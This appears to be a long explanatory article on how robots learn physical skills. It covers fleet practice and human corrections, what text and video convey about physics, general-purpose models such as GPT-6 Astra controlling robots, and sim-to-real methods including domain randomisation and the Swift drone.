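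This suggests that outcomes matter as well as the amount of data. But the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two effects, because the methods started from different policies and the practice data for Learning while Deploying also included human corrections.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* separates the effect of corrections from that of practice more clearly, because the robots received corrections first and practised afterwards. Across five tasks, policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 36.3 per cent of the time on average. Human corrections raised this to 81.0 per cent. Practice with no new demonstrations or corrections then raised it to 97.3 per cent.

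In this last stage, the policy imitated only successful runs. When a run failed, the software took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end and searched the successful runs, including those by other robots, for the most similar-looking passages. The policy then trained on those passages more often, to improve its handling of situations that had led to failure.

| Task | Robots practising | Failures in 120 runs, before practice | Failures in 120 runs, after practice |
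|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 17 | 2 |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 48 | 3 |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 25 | 2 |

The flower result differs by only one run and means very little, but the other four differences are substantial. The tests used two robots that had supplied none of the training data, though they were the same model as the rest. Six people also did the tasks by remote control and succeeded about 81 per cent of the time on average. Corrections had therefore brought the policies roughly to the level of the human operators, and practice took them well past it.

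More corrections don't seem to have been a substitute for practice. As the fleet grew, the results of training on corrections levelled off for two tasks and got worse for the stool, possibly because people could not watch so many robots closely enough. The results of practice generally kept improving as the fleet grew, with phone packing rising from 86.7 per cent with 16 robots to 98.3 per cent with 96. Each robot practised for the same time regardless of fleet size, so larger fleets also had more data, and the comparison can't show whether variety among the robots mattered. With only eight robots, practice left the stool and phone-packing policies worse than before.

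Corrections still removed more failures in total than practice did. They cut the average failure rate from 63.7 to 19.0 per cent, and practice then cut it to 2.7 per cent. Practice always began from a corrected policy, so these figures don't show how well it would have worked starting from demonstrations alone.

Comparisons between methods call for more caution than the gains from practice, because each team ran its rivals' methods itself. In the fleet experiments, the phone-packing policy's score fell slightly, from 79.2 to 75.0 per cent, after a single round of RECAP. The fall may be due more to that team's implementation than to RECAP itself.

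### What a real trial costs

Human labor remains the main obstacle to cheap practice. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends on people to label outcomes, make corrections and reset the scene after each attempt. The 96-robot fleet practiced without corrections, but operators still had to label every run and put the phone, charger and cable back for the next one. Computing adds to the expense, as each round of RECAP training used on average about 200 hours of processing on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

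Measuring success also takes robot time. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, evaluated seven models in more than 800 attempts of 90 seconds each. This took over 20 hours, even though each model tried each task variant only once.

Improvements take more real trials to measure as policies get better. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a team needs about 2,300 runs of each policy. At 90 seconds a run, that is 58 hours per policy, not counting resets. Learning from failures also slows down, because a policy that fails 2 per cent of the time produces only one failure in 50 attempts.

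Adding synthetic trials is one way to reduce the number of real ones needed. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used real attempts to correct a world model, then trained the policy partly on synthetic trials that the model generated. They report a gain of 39.2 percentage points over the original policy and an 11.6 per cent improvement from the synthetic trials.

Figures for mechanical wear are harder to find. The nearest is the fault rate in the 96-robot run, where a fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, or about once per robot every 35 hours. In one case, a robot lost the link to a motion sensor in its base and was running again 13 minutes later. Faults took up only 1.3 per cent of total robot time, because the other robots kept running. But the fault rate includes software crashes and lost connections as well as hardware problems, and excludes gradual wear on joints and grippers.

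Safety during practice depends largely on limiting exploration. In RECAP, the robot varies its behaviour slightly at random but has no method for deliberately trying new strategies. A person may step in to show it something different or to prevent a serious failure. This is sensible when the starting policy is reasonable, but it makes practice better at refining a known method than at discovering a new one.

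### Which tasks robots have learned this way

The successful tasks now involve cloth, liquids, screws, plugs and cardboard, a considerable advance on grasping. π∗0.6 also worked for long periods. According to the paper, it made espresso for 13 hours without a break, though Physical Intelligence gives the hours as 5:30am to 11:30pm, which is 18 hours. In a factory, it assembled and labelled 59 boxes for packing chocolates.

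All the policies that reached 90 per cent or more had learned from human demonstrations before they practised. Without demonstrations, a robot might never succeed, and so would have no successful attempts to learn from. The experiments also provide little evidence about how well a robot that has practised folding shirts will do at a task it hasn't practised. Physical Intelligence trained a separate policy for each task and tested it in the setting where it had practised. Learning while Deploying used one policy for eight tasks, but it had practised all eight.

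They also involve tasks where the result is visible within minutes and a failure does little damage, such as spilling some coffee or crushing a cardboard box. Learning by trial and error is much less attractive for a robot that lifts hospital patients or a cart that brakes near people, so engineers have a strong reason to let those failures happen in a simulator.

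## How much of the physical world do text and video carry?

Learning from records of real crashes takes even less effort than crashing a cart in a simulator, because people have already written about many crashes and filmed some. Most large models train mainly on text, images and video. For a general-purpose model, such records may be the only evidence it gets about floors and brakes.

### From an event to a sentence

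A physical fact usually reaches text in two steps. Someone perceives an event and then reports it. Suppose a night-shift worker sees the warehouse cart brake on the wet floor and writes "cart skidded a bit in aisle 4". This sentence is evidence about the floor because the floor helped cause it, but the evidence is weak. "A bit" fits any friction coefficient from 0.3 to 0.5. A cart braking from 2 m/s would stop in 68 cm at the lower value and 41 cm at the higher one, and the braking software has to distinguish between the two.

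Text can carry exact measurements. If the worker had read the rangefinder and written "0.51 m from 2 m/s", a reader could have calculated μ = 0.4 as accurately as the cart's software did. Engineering handbooks preserve such measurements very well. Text mostly lacks what nobody measured or thought worth writing down.

Written descriptions typically leave out forces and timing. People rarely know how many newtons they use to grip a cup, and their fingers tighten on a slipping one before they could describe what is happening. Skill is even harder to write down. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), the philosopher Michael Polanyi explained that cyclists keep their balance by steering, for a given lean, along a curve whose tightness is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and reading it doesn't teach anyone to ride. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry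 Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working one.

Events also aren't reported in proportion to how often they happen. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme showed in 2013 that "murdered" is more common in text than "exhaled", because nobody remarks on ordinary breathing. For physical skills, failures are probably the most damaging omission. In the coin-toss trial, the gentle grip dropped 22.5 per cent of parcels. Suppose the gripper's manufacturer is ten times as likely to publish an account of a successful pick as of a drop. Readers would then learn of 2.25 drops for every 77.5 successes, an apparent failure rate of 2.8 per cent. Reading more of these accounts would make them more confident in the wrong figure.

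### What models recover from text alone

Early studies found that text carries a surprising amount of information about the physical world. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how text-trained language models represent colour words with how the same colours are arranged in a space based on human vision. The two arrangements matched better than chance, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 a few examples in which words such as "left" described positions in a small text grid. The model could often apply the scheme to directions missing from the examples. These results, which come from models now long out of date, suggest that language carries the relations between physical properties, such as which colours are similar and which directions are opposite.

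In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues published a much broader comparison in *Nature Human Behaviour*, using about 4,400 English words that people had already rated in two surveys. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on mostly non-sensory properties, such as how pleasant or exciting they are. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience a thing through each sense and through actions with each part of the body, such as the hand or foot. The researchers asked for the same ratings from GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained on text, and from GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images.

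The models agreed with people most closely on the non-sensory properties, less closely on the sensory ones and least on those related to movement. Models trained on images did better on properties related to vision. GPT-4 was also stronger than GPT-3.5 in many other respects, but that wouldn't obviously give it an advantage on visual properties in particular. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), suggested that a model might not need every sense to represent concepts as people do, because agreement with people did not seem to rise in proportion to sensory input.

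Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou reported a much larger difference when models had to produce their own associations (*The Grounding Gap*, May 2026). They gave 21 language models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations for each. For "art", a person might think of a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. Another language model sorted the answers into four categories: sensory and motor content, emotions and internal states, social content, and verbal associations. They then calculated the share of answers in each category for every noun, and correlated the models' shares with those of people who had done the same task.

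The best model's average correlation was 0.37, compared with an estimated correlation of about 0.97 between two groups of people. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Models relied more than people on verbal associations and mentioned fewer emotions and internal states. They also resembled one another more than people, and larger models did not reliably do better. The results barely changed when people re-sorted the answers from three of the models.

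The models did far better when the researchers asked for ratings directly. On 751 nouns and 14 properties, including colour, touch and movement, the best model scored 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people, and here larger models scored higher than smaller ones. Sensory properties were again a weak point in the two models the team examined more closely. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have much of the relevant information but don't use it as people do when answering freely, and that more text is unlikely to change this.

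That conclusion may be right, but it concerns how closely models resemble people. A model that associates "justice" with "law" rather than with anger hasn't made an error that a sensor could detect. The same is true of a model that rates how much "daisy" involves smell differently than people do, since it may still predict accurately how tall daisies grow. Xu's study is more relevant to physical knowledge because the weakness it found is in touch and movement, which people also find hard to describe.

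### Colour knowledge in people born blind

People who have never seen can learn about colour only from what others tell them and from their own reasoning, so their knowledge of colour is an unusually clean test of how much testimony conveys.

In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 adults who had been blind from birth, and two groups of sighted adults, to sort and order animals by their appearance. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially about size, shape and skin texture. They agreed least about colour, although sighted people found colour the easiest property to put into words. If blind people mainly remembered descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have done especially well on colour. The blind participants' mistakes suggested that they inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

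A 2021 study by Kim, Bedny and others found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups judged that two bananas or two stop signs would probably be the same colour, while two cars might well differ. Both groups also gave similar explanations for these judgements and made similar inferences about invented objects. From testimony, the blind adults had apparently learned why things have the colours they do better than they had learned the colours themselves.

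"Yellow" appears near "banana" in a language model's training text far more often than any blind person has heard the two together, so the model probably won't share that particular gap. But inference may help a model as it helped the blind participants. A reader with a good general theory can work out facts that nobody reported, so the omissions in text don't set a fixed limit on what a model can learn from it. However, the blind participants had spent their lives handling fruit and walking around cars, so their success with colour doesn't show that testimony would be enough for a learner with no senses at all.

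### What a camera adds

Giving a model a description in place of a picture is one way to measure what the description leaves out. Berman, Ilie and colleagues did this in *Claude plays robotics* (Anthropic, 2026) with language models controlling a simulated robot arm. Gemini 3.1 described the camera images in words. Older Claude models made more progress with the descriptions than with the images, apparently because they were poor at reading positions from pictures. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse with the descriptions, and Gemini's own performance fell further. The images therefore contained useful information that the descriptions lacked, though only the newer models could use it.

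Video is a sensor record. Light from the event forms each frame, so the camera records details whether or not anyone notices them. At 30 frames a second, a camera would capture about 15 frames of the cart's half-second stop. If distances were marked on the floor, a viewer could measure the deceleration from those frames as 3.9 m/s² and divide by g to get μ = 0.4, without relying on what anyone in the warehouse knew about friction.

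The same footage contains no information about the cart's mass, which cancels out of the stopping distance. A 50 kg cart and a 500 kg cart would look identical on film until they hit the wall 0.40 m away. The lighter cart would hit it with about 22 joules of energy and the heavier one with about 215.

Ordinary footage also lacks the commands that produced the movement. It may show a gripper closing but not how much force the controller commanded. Film of the warehouse operators would be confounded in the same way as their log, since a camera can't record weight either.

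### Physical laws or familiar appearances?

A network may not learn a physical law from footage, even when the footage contains enough information to work it out. Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with videos from a simple two-dimensional simulator, whose laws they knew exactly. The videos showed balls moving at constant speed, colliding without losing energy, or following the curved path of a thrown object. The team trained video generators of several sizes and measured how the balls moved in the generated videos.

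The results were almost perfect for balls with sizes and speeds in the range covered by training. Outside that range, errors were roughly ten times as large, and neither more data nor a bigger network fixed them. A generator trained only on slow and fast balls tended to give a medium-speed ball one of the speeds from its training videos. When the training videos contained red balls and blue squares, a blue ball turned into a blue square. Kang and colleagues concluded that the networks were imitating the most similar training example rather than applying a rule. The networks matched examples mainly by colour, followed by size, speed and shape.

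Variety in the training data did help with new combinations of familiar objects. When the number of scene types in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of physically abnormal videos fell from 67 to 10 per cent. A generator trained on enough varied footage may therefore produce videos that look right in most everyday scenes without learning any physical law. Such a generator would be little help with braking the cart from 3 m/s, a speed missing from its log.

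Saman Motamed and colleagues published Physics-IQ, a benchmark for video models, in 2025. They staged 66 scenes involving solids, liquids, light, heat and magnetism, and filmed each scene twice from three angles. A model receives the beginning of a scene and generates the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how much things move. Because real events never repeat exactly, a score of 100 per cent means the match is as close as that between two real takes of the same scene.

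The best model tested scored less than 30 per cent. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at about 10 per cent, even though its videos were the hardest for another AI model to tell from real ones, so a realistic appearance was a poor guide to physical accuracy.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In October 2025, Jianhao Yuan and colleagues won a Physics-IQ competition with about 63 per cent. Their method starts several possible continuations of a scene and uses a second learned model to steer towards the most physically plausible. So some of the improvement comes from searching among guesses. A higher score also doesn't settle the question Kang and colleagues raised, because a network could do well on everyday scenes by imitating similar ones.

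### Combining human video with robot data

A robot needs to predict the results of its own commands, but ordinary video doesn't record such commands. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a world model that infers the missing actions. Their Nvidia-led team assembled 44,711 hours of first-person video of people at work in homes, factories, shops and offices. Nearly all of it was crowdsourced, with a written description of each task but no measurements of hand movement.

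A first network learns to infer the actions. Its encoder receives two successive frames and reduces the change between them to 32 numbers. Its decoder reconstructs the second frame from the first frame and those numbers. Since 32 numbers can't hold a whole picture, the encoder has to keep the most important changes, which in first-person video are mostly the person's own movements. The team calls these 32 numbers a *latent action*.

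DreamDojo learns to predict human video from earlier frames and the latent actions. The team then replaces the layer that receives the latent actions with a new one that takes the target robot's commands, and trains the whole network on recordings of that robot. These recordings pair each command with the camera footage that followed. They can come from just a few settings because the human video has already supplied the variety.

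To find out what the human video contributed, the team tested several versions on a humanoid robot handling objects and making movements that were absent from its own training data. The scores below are in decibels and measure how closely the predicted frames matched the real ones, with higher scores being better:

| Extra training on human video | Laboratory test | Household-objects test |
|---|---|---|
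| None | 20.58 | 19.95 |
| Video only | 20.80 | 19.92 |
| Video with latent actions | 20.91 | 20.34 |
| Video with measured hand movements | 20.96 | 20.47 |

Video alone helped a little in one test and not at all in the other. Latent actions brought the scores fairly close to those from measured hand movements, which require special gloves or a headset to record. This fits the argument that prediction without actions teaches a model what usually happens next but not what its own actions will cause. But the differences are small, and the 0.39 decibels that latent actions added in the second test amount to about 9 per cent less squared error. All four versions also started from Cosmos-Predict2.5, a model already trained on a large amount of video, and finished training on the same robot recordings. The table therefore shows the value of additional human video, not how well a model would do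 without any video.

Volunteers who compared the predicted videos saw a clearer difference. They preferred the larger final DreamDojo model to Cosmos-Predict2.5 about 73 per cent of the time, both for the physics of the objects and for how well the robot followed its commands.

DreamDojo also helped a robot choose actions. In a fruit-packing task, five versions of a policy each proposed an action, DreamDojo predicted the results as video, and another network picked the action that seemed to bring the robot closest to finishing. This nearly doubled the success rate compared with choosing among the proposals at random.

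DreamDojo's main weakness is in generating failures. Gao and colleagues ran different versions of a fruit-packing policy both on a real robot and inside DreamDojo. The two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.995, but the rates in DreamDojo were often too high, which the team attributes to its difficulty in generating subtle failures. It also did badly with unusual actions, such as slapping or fast waving. The team suggests adding recordings of policies' own attempts to the training data, because these would include the failures that skilled demonstrations mostly leave out.

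### General-purpose models in control of robots

At the beginning of 2026, OpenAI's researchers thought video models such as Sora would be the best basis for robotics, according to a company spokeswoman cited in Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026). By November the company had disbanded its separate robotics team because it thought it could apply general models such as GPT-6 Astra directly to robots.

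This changed quickly. In January, *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) still treated it as an open question whether general-purpose models could match robot-specific ones without robotics training. In much of the work at the time, models wrote control code, the method *CaP-Bench* tests. Models had some success at this, but The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes how much they depended on ready-made functions from engineers.

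In July, Berman and colleagues reported that models choosing each movement of a simulated arm themselves completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The models used camera images and readings from force sensors in the gripper. MolmoAct, a much smaller model made for robots, scored 86 per cent on the same benchmark, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. The models did poorly partly because they had trouble judging where things were. On ten of the tasks, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6 to 32 per cent when it could point a cursor at part of the image and get back the name and distance of the object there.

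OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents it as the best model for operating computers, but users soon connected it to robot arms as well. The independent evaluator Robocurve had models place a block in a bowl by controlling a robot directly. Astra succeeded 95 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5 per cent of the time, Robocurve's co-founder told Understanding Robots.

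Nvidia found something similar on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot handles objects. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports that Astra, which Nvidia had not fine-tuned on robot data, succeeded in 66.3 per cent of attempts when it chose movements directly and 74.8 per cent when it worked in a continuing session of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The best specialised model on the public leaderboard scored 51.0 per cent, though in a separate evaluation. Two specialised models that Nvidia ran itself scored 36.8 and 28.0 per cent.

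Astra therefore seems able to control robots on basic tasks without training for those tasks, but it is slow and expensive. In Nvidia's test, choosing movements directly took about 18.6 seconds per decision, while the specialised models took milliseconds. An 18-second delay is acceptable for stacking blocks but too long for catching a slipping cup. The Codex version cost about $36 per successful task.

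Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November test in which the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had nine general-purpose models direct a simulated humanoid robot. The models wrote the code that directed the robot, while separate software kept it balanced. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 71 out of 100. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but they struggled with harder tasks that involved handling objects. None of them put any laundry into a washing machine, and together they racked five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Every robot that put a box on a shelf squeezed it between its palms, without using its fingers. In a separate test with a fragile dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, even though they had been told it was fragile.

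Grasping depends on contact forces and timing, which text and video convey poorly. This missing knowledge may partly explain these failures, but the connection between model and robot matters too. When Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright with real robot arms, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. With the same model and improved control software, it succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

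Astra's success also doesn't show that text and video are enough, because it may have trained on robot data. Vedder writes that Astra's training included predicting first-person human video and recordings of people operating robots remotely. He credits this training for its ability to control robots, though he cites only Robocurve, not OpenAI. If he is right, Astra had already learned from real robots' movements and their results, as DreamDojo did in its last stage of training. "No task-specific training" would then mean only that nobody had trained it on the robot and task in the test.

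These models also receive sensor feedback while they work, in the form of a new image after each movement, and Artificial Analysis allowed five practice runs per task before the scored attempts. The feedback makes a large difference. On simple control problems such as balancing a pendulum, Berman and colleagues found that successive Claude models mostly had similar results on their first attempts, but the newer ones did better when they could try again. In another test, models had to steer a simulated four-legged robot through an L-shaped hallway by planning every command in advance from a map, with no camera. Most models struggled at first. Claude Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, but on a longer and harder course it failed every time, even after twenty practice runs.

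## Can a hand-built simulator replace real trials?

The four-legged robot in the L-shaped hallway existed only in software, so its collisions damaged nothing. Simulation can also be much faster than real trials. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a walking robot in a simulator that ran about a thousand times faster than real time on a personal computer, so an hour of computing provided about six weeks of practice. How much of that practice is useful depends on the reality gap, since a policy that walks perfectly in simulation may fall over on its first real step.

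### Where the reality gap comes from

Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of lecture notes, compares one step in a simulator with the same step in reality:

x_sim(t+1) = f_sim(x(t), u(t), e)

x_real(t+1) = f_real(x(t), u(t))

x is the situation, u is the robot's command, and e stands for the simulator's parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients. The simulated and real results can differ because e is wrong, as with the warehouse cart, or because the simulator's equations (f_sim) leave out something that happens in the world.

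Missing effects are harder to fix than wrong parameters. Suppose a second cart's brakes take 0.1 s to lock the wheels, but the simulator assumes that they lock at once. On a floor where μ is 0.4, a cart moving at 2 m/s travels 0.20 m before the wheels lock and 0.51 m afterwards, or 0.71 m in total. An engineer who doesn't know about the delay can make the simulator match this stop by lowering μ to 0.29. But the simulator is then wrong at other speeds:

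| Speed | Simulated stop, μ = 0.29, no delay | Real stop, μ = 0.4, delay of 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.18 m | 0.23 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.71 m | 0.71 m |
| 3 m/s | 1.60 m | 1.45 m |

No value of μ fits all three stops, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance travelled during the delay grows only in proportion to it.

Simulators of real robots leave out much more than this. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) mentions parts that bend, play between gear teeth, wear and the flow of fluids. It also notes that simulated cameras often lack the richness and noise of real ones. Soft contact is hard to simulate too, because a rubber fingertip changes shape as it presses on something, and this changes how well it grips.

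Training can make a small error more damaging. Suppose a policy earns more reward the closer the cart stops to a wall. In the original simulator, where μ is 0.6, training pushes the braking point towards 0.34 m from the wall, because the simulated cart then stops just short of it. On the real floor, where μ is 0.4, a cart that brakes there hits the wall at about 1.2 m/s. This is called model exploitation, and the policy relies more on the wrong value as training optimises harder.

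An inaccurate simulator can still produce a good policy. Braking 0.80 m from the wall works for either value of μ. *Discussion and Open Problems*, an overview of unanswered questions in the field, therefore considers the gap in performance more important in practice than the mismatch in physics. (Some researchers use "reality gap" for the mismatch itself.)

### Measuring the robot and randomising the rest

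The most direct remedy is *system identification*, measuring the real system and tuning the simulator to match. Hwangbo and colleagues estimated the masses of their robot's parts from its design files. They expected errors of up to about 20 per cent, because the files didn't fully account for cables and electronics.

To handle this uncertainty, they used *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator during training so that the policy has to work across a range of conditions. They trained on 30 versions of the robot, varying the masses of its parts by up to 15 per cent and their centres of mass by up to 2 cm.

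For the cart, engineers might vary μ between 0.3 and 0.7. A policy that has to stop in time at every value will brake 0.68 m from the wall, which works on the real floor without anyone measuring μ. But the policy is too cautious on a dry floor, where the cart stops 34 cm short of the wall. It would also fail on an oil spill where μ is 0.1, because the cart would need 2.04 m to stop. Randomisation is unreliable outside the range that engineers choose, and they may not think to vary the brake delay at all.

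Tobin and colleagues randomised the simulated images instead of the physics. They trained a network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. The simulated training scenes had random colours and patterns on every surface, random lighting and camera positions, and up to ten irrelevant objects, with no attempt at realism. On 480 real images, the network's average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the most accurate detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

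Accuracy depended on this variety, and dropped sharply with fewer than 1,000 textures. When the team left irrelevant objects out of the training scenes, the average error on real tables with such objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. But the simulator only had to show where things were, and ordinary planning software carried out the grasp, so the experiment provides little evidence that randomisation can make up for badly simulated contact.

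A policy can also learn to adapt to the conditions it meets. A lecture from Stanford (2026) describes a two-stage method for walking robots. A teacher policy trains with information that only a simulator can supply directly, such as the exact friction and terrain. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher from a recent history of joint angles and body movements, which contains clues about friction because a slipping foot moves differently from one that grips.

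PolySim, a method from October 2025, randomises the simulator itself by training a policy across several simulators. Each has different quirks, so the policy gains less from exploiting those of any one simulator. The newsletter *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* reports that the resulting policy worked on a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further training.

### Learning what the equations leave out

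Hwangbo and colleagues worked with ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. Its 12 joints contain springs as well as motors, and each command passes through several layers of software before it produces a turning force, or torque. The team first tried a simulator with ideal motors that responded instantly. They then tried a detailed model that used the motors' real control code, and spent more than a week tuning it by hand. With either of the resulting policies, the real robot shook its legs violently and fell before completing a step.

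The researchers solved this by learning the motors' behaviour from sensor data. ANYmal moved its feet up and down in waves while they pushed it around and recorded the movement and torque of each joint. Because all 12 joints were identical and each produced 400 readings a second, less than four minutes of movement gave over a million samples. A small network learned to predict a joint's torque from its speed and its distance from the commanded position, now and in the previous 0.02 s. The joints can produce up to 40 newton-metres of torque. On data from later walking, the network's average error was 0.97 newton-metres, compared with 5.74 for the ideal motor model.

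The team put this network into the simulator, kept ordinary physics equations for the rest of the body, and trained new policies. With one, the real robot ran at 1.5 m/s, compared with 1.58 m/s in simulation, and beat ANYmal's previous speed record by 25 per cent. Another got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen positions tested. This recovery policy worked on its first real attempt, but the team used the real trials to adjust it, relaxing a limit on joint speed so that it succeeded from all nine positions.

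### How the Swift drone used real flights

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to errors in perception. Its system, Swift, flies a small four-rotor drone through seven gates on a 75-metre lap. Swift has to estimate its position using only an onboard camera and motion sensors, while the drone travels fast enough to blur the image.

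Training took four steps:

1. The team built a simulator from equations for flight, the motors and the battery, with aerodynamic values fitted to real flights on the race track. A policy practised in it for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes.
2. This policy flew three full runs on the real track, about 50 seconds in total. A motion-capture system, which tracks the drone with external cameras, supplied its true position. The drone also recorded its own less accurate estimates.
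3. The team used these recordings to fit one correction for the simulator's physics and another for the drone's position estimates.
4. The policy trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator, then raced with onboard sensors alone.

The physics correction adds a learned *residual*, the difference between the real and simulated accelerations:

a_corrected = a_simulated + a_residual(s, c)

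where s is the drone's state and c is the commanded thrust. To estimate the residual, the software finds the five most similar moments in the recordings and averages their differences. For example, if the real drone accelerated 0.8 m/s² less than predicted at those five moments, on average, the simulator subtracts 0.8 m/s².

Errors in the drone's position estimates are less repeatable, so a single average would represent them poorly. The team instead fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can generate new random errors resembling the recorded ones. This let the team train the policy on estimates that drifted realistically.

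The team used the 50 seconds of flight only for these two corrections. The aerodynamic values came from other flights with motion capture, and the battery and motor models were fitted to logs from the drone's flight controller. Still, Swift needed far less real practice than reinforcement learning usually requires.

Swift raced three champion pilots, who had a week to practise on the track. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Kaufmann and colleagues report a best race time of 17.465 seconds for Swift and 17.956 for Vanover, the fastest human. Swift won 15 of the 25 races in total. If it were only evenly matched with the pilots, it would still win at least that many about one time in five, so the wins alone don't show that it was better than them, but they do show that a policy trained almost entirely in simulation can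 compete at their level.

The team ran tests in simulation, rather than in real races, to see what happens without the corrections. They compared Swift with a policy trained in a simplified simulator, a version of that policy with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller following a precomputed path. All four completed the track under ideal conditions, and the conventional controller was fastest. When the team made either the aerodynamics or the position estimates more realistic, none of the three alternatives finished a lap. Swift finished in every condition and was only slightly slower.

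This comparison favours Swift, because the noisy position estimates came from the same error model it had trained with. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge this and ran another test in which the alternatives also used the error model. The alternatives got further around the track than before, but only Swift completed it reliably.

In the flights used to collect data, a policy without either correction completed full three-lap runs on the real drone when motion capture supplied its position, so the simulator's physics, with its fitted aerodynamics, must already have been good enough for that. Errors in the drone's estimate of its own position were probably the larger remaining problem, though only a real race without the corrections could confirm this.

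### Why walking transfers more easily than handling objects

The hardest parts of a walking robot to simulate are mostly its joints. Engineers can measure them once, because the robot has the same joints wherever it goes. Standard equations describe the rest of ANYmal well, since it consists of rigid parts on good bearings. A robot that handles objects, however, may handle a different one each time. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) points out that an object's shape, weight and friction may be uncertain, and that cables, packaging and tools deform in ways that simple models can't fully capture.

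Many walking policies also need no camera, so the simulator doesn't have to produce realistic images. FALCON, a humanoid controller described in the Stanford lecture, uses only readings from the robot's own body. During training, a separate network that scores its actions also receives the robot's true speed and the force on its hands. The real robot doesn't need this information because the scoring network is used only in training. A robot usually needs vision to find a cup, however, and the simulator must then produce realistic images as well as accurate physics.

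Walking also leaves more room for error. If a foot lands a centimetre out of place, the next step can often correct it, but a plug a centimetre from its socket won't go in. The amount of contact seems to matter less than the room for error, since ANYmal's recovery from falls involved contact between its body, legs and the ground. Those contacts were between rigid parts the team had already modelled.

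Researchers have extended the methods used for walking to control a humanoid's whole body. Shi's *From Sim2Real 1.0 to 4.0 for Humanoid Whole Body Control* describes a system that adapts more than 10,000 recorded human movements to a humanoid's body, filters out those it can't perform, and trains a policy in simulation that uses only observations available on the real robot. *From Simulation to Reality*, a dissertation on simulated training, reports transfer to six robot platforms within weeks. To learn to play the piano with two hands, however, a policy needed an expert's notes on which finger should play each key, in addition to a simulator and a reward.

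Simulated training for handling objects has improved too. Horizon Robotics' *Scaling Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* trained a vision-language-action model in 100 simulated scenes produced by a generative model. The model's success rate on a real robot rose from 21.7 to 75 per cent, measured over 240 attempts across 12 scenes. Variety helped, as it had for Tobin and colleagues. In simulation, training on 50 scenes instead of one raised success in unfamiliar scenes by 24.7 percentage points.

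Vision-language-action models usually train first on real robot recordings, so these gains don't show that simulation alone could have trained the policy. Policies trained with Nvidia's *SimFoundry*, a system for generating simulated scenes, also transferred directly to a real robot, but adding a small amount of real data improved them. *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026), which introduces over 10,000 hours of simulated data for more than 200 tasks, concludes that such data can substitute for real data, though only "under controlled conditions".

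### Will simulators built from real scenes be enough?

Vedder expects the winning approach in robotics to be "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", in which a policy is trained in a conventional physics simulator built from a real scene and then put back on the real robot. He expects this partly because reinforcement learning improved language models, and he argues that robots are still at the earlier stage of imitating people.

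The comparison with language models is imperfect because running a program shows what it really does, while a robot simulator, like the materials simulator Silver and Sutton suggest, can be inaccurate. If it is, reinforcement learning may make a policy reliable only in simulation.

World Labs is building a pipeline much like the one Vedder describes. In an earlier project with the simulation company Lightwheel, World Labs used its Marble model to turn a lightweight capture of a real place, such as a 360-degree image, into a 3D scene. The team imported the scene into Isaac Sim, Nvidia's physics simulator, and added robots and objects with suitable physical properties. In July 2026, World Labs acquired the robotics company SceniX and presented a more ambitious system that reconstructs a real task as a simulation, then creates thousands of variations with different objects, clutter, lighting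 and physics.

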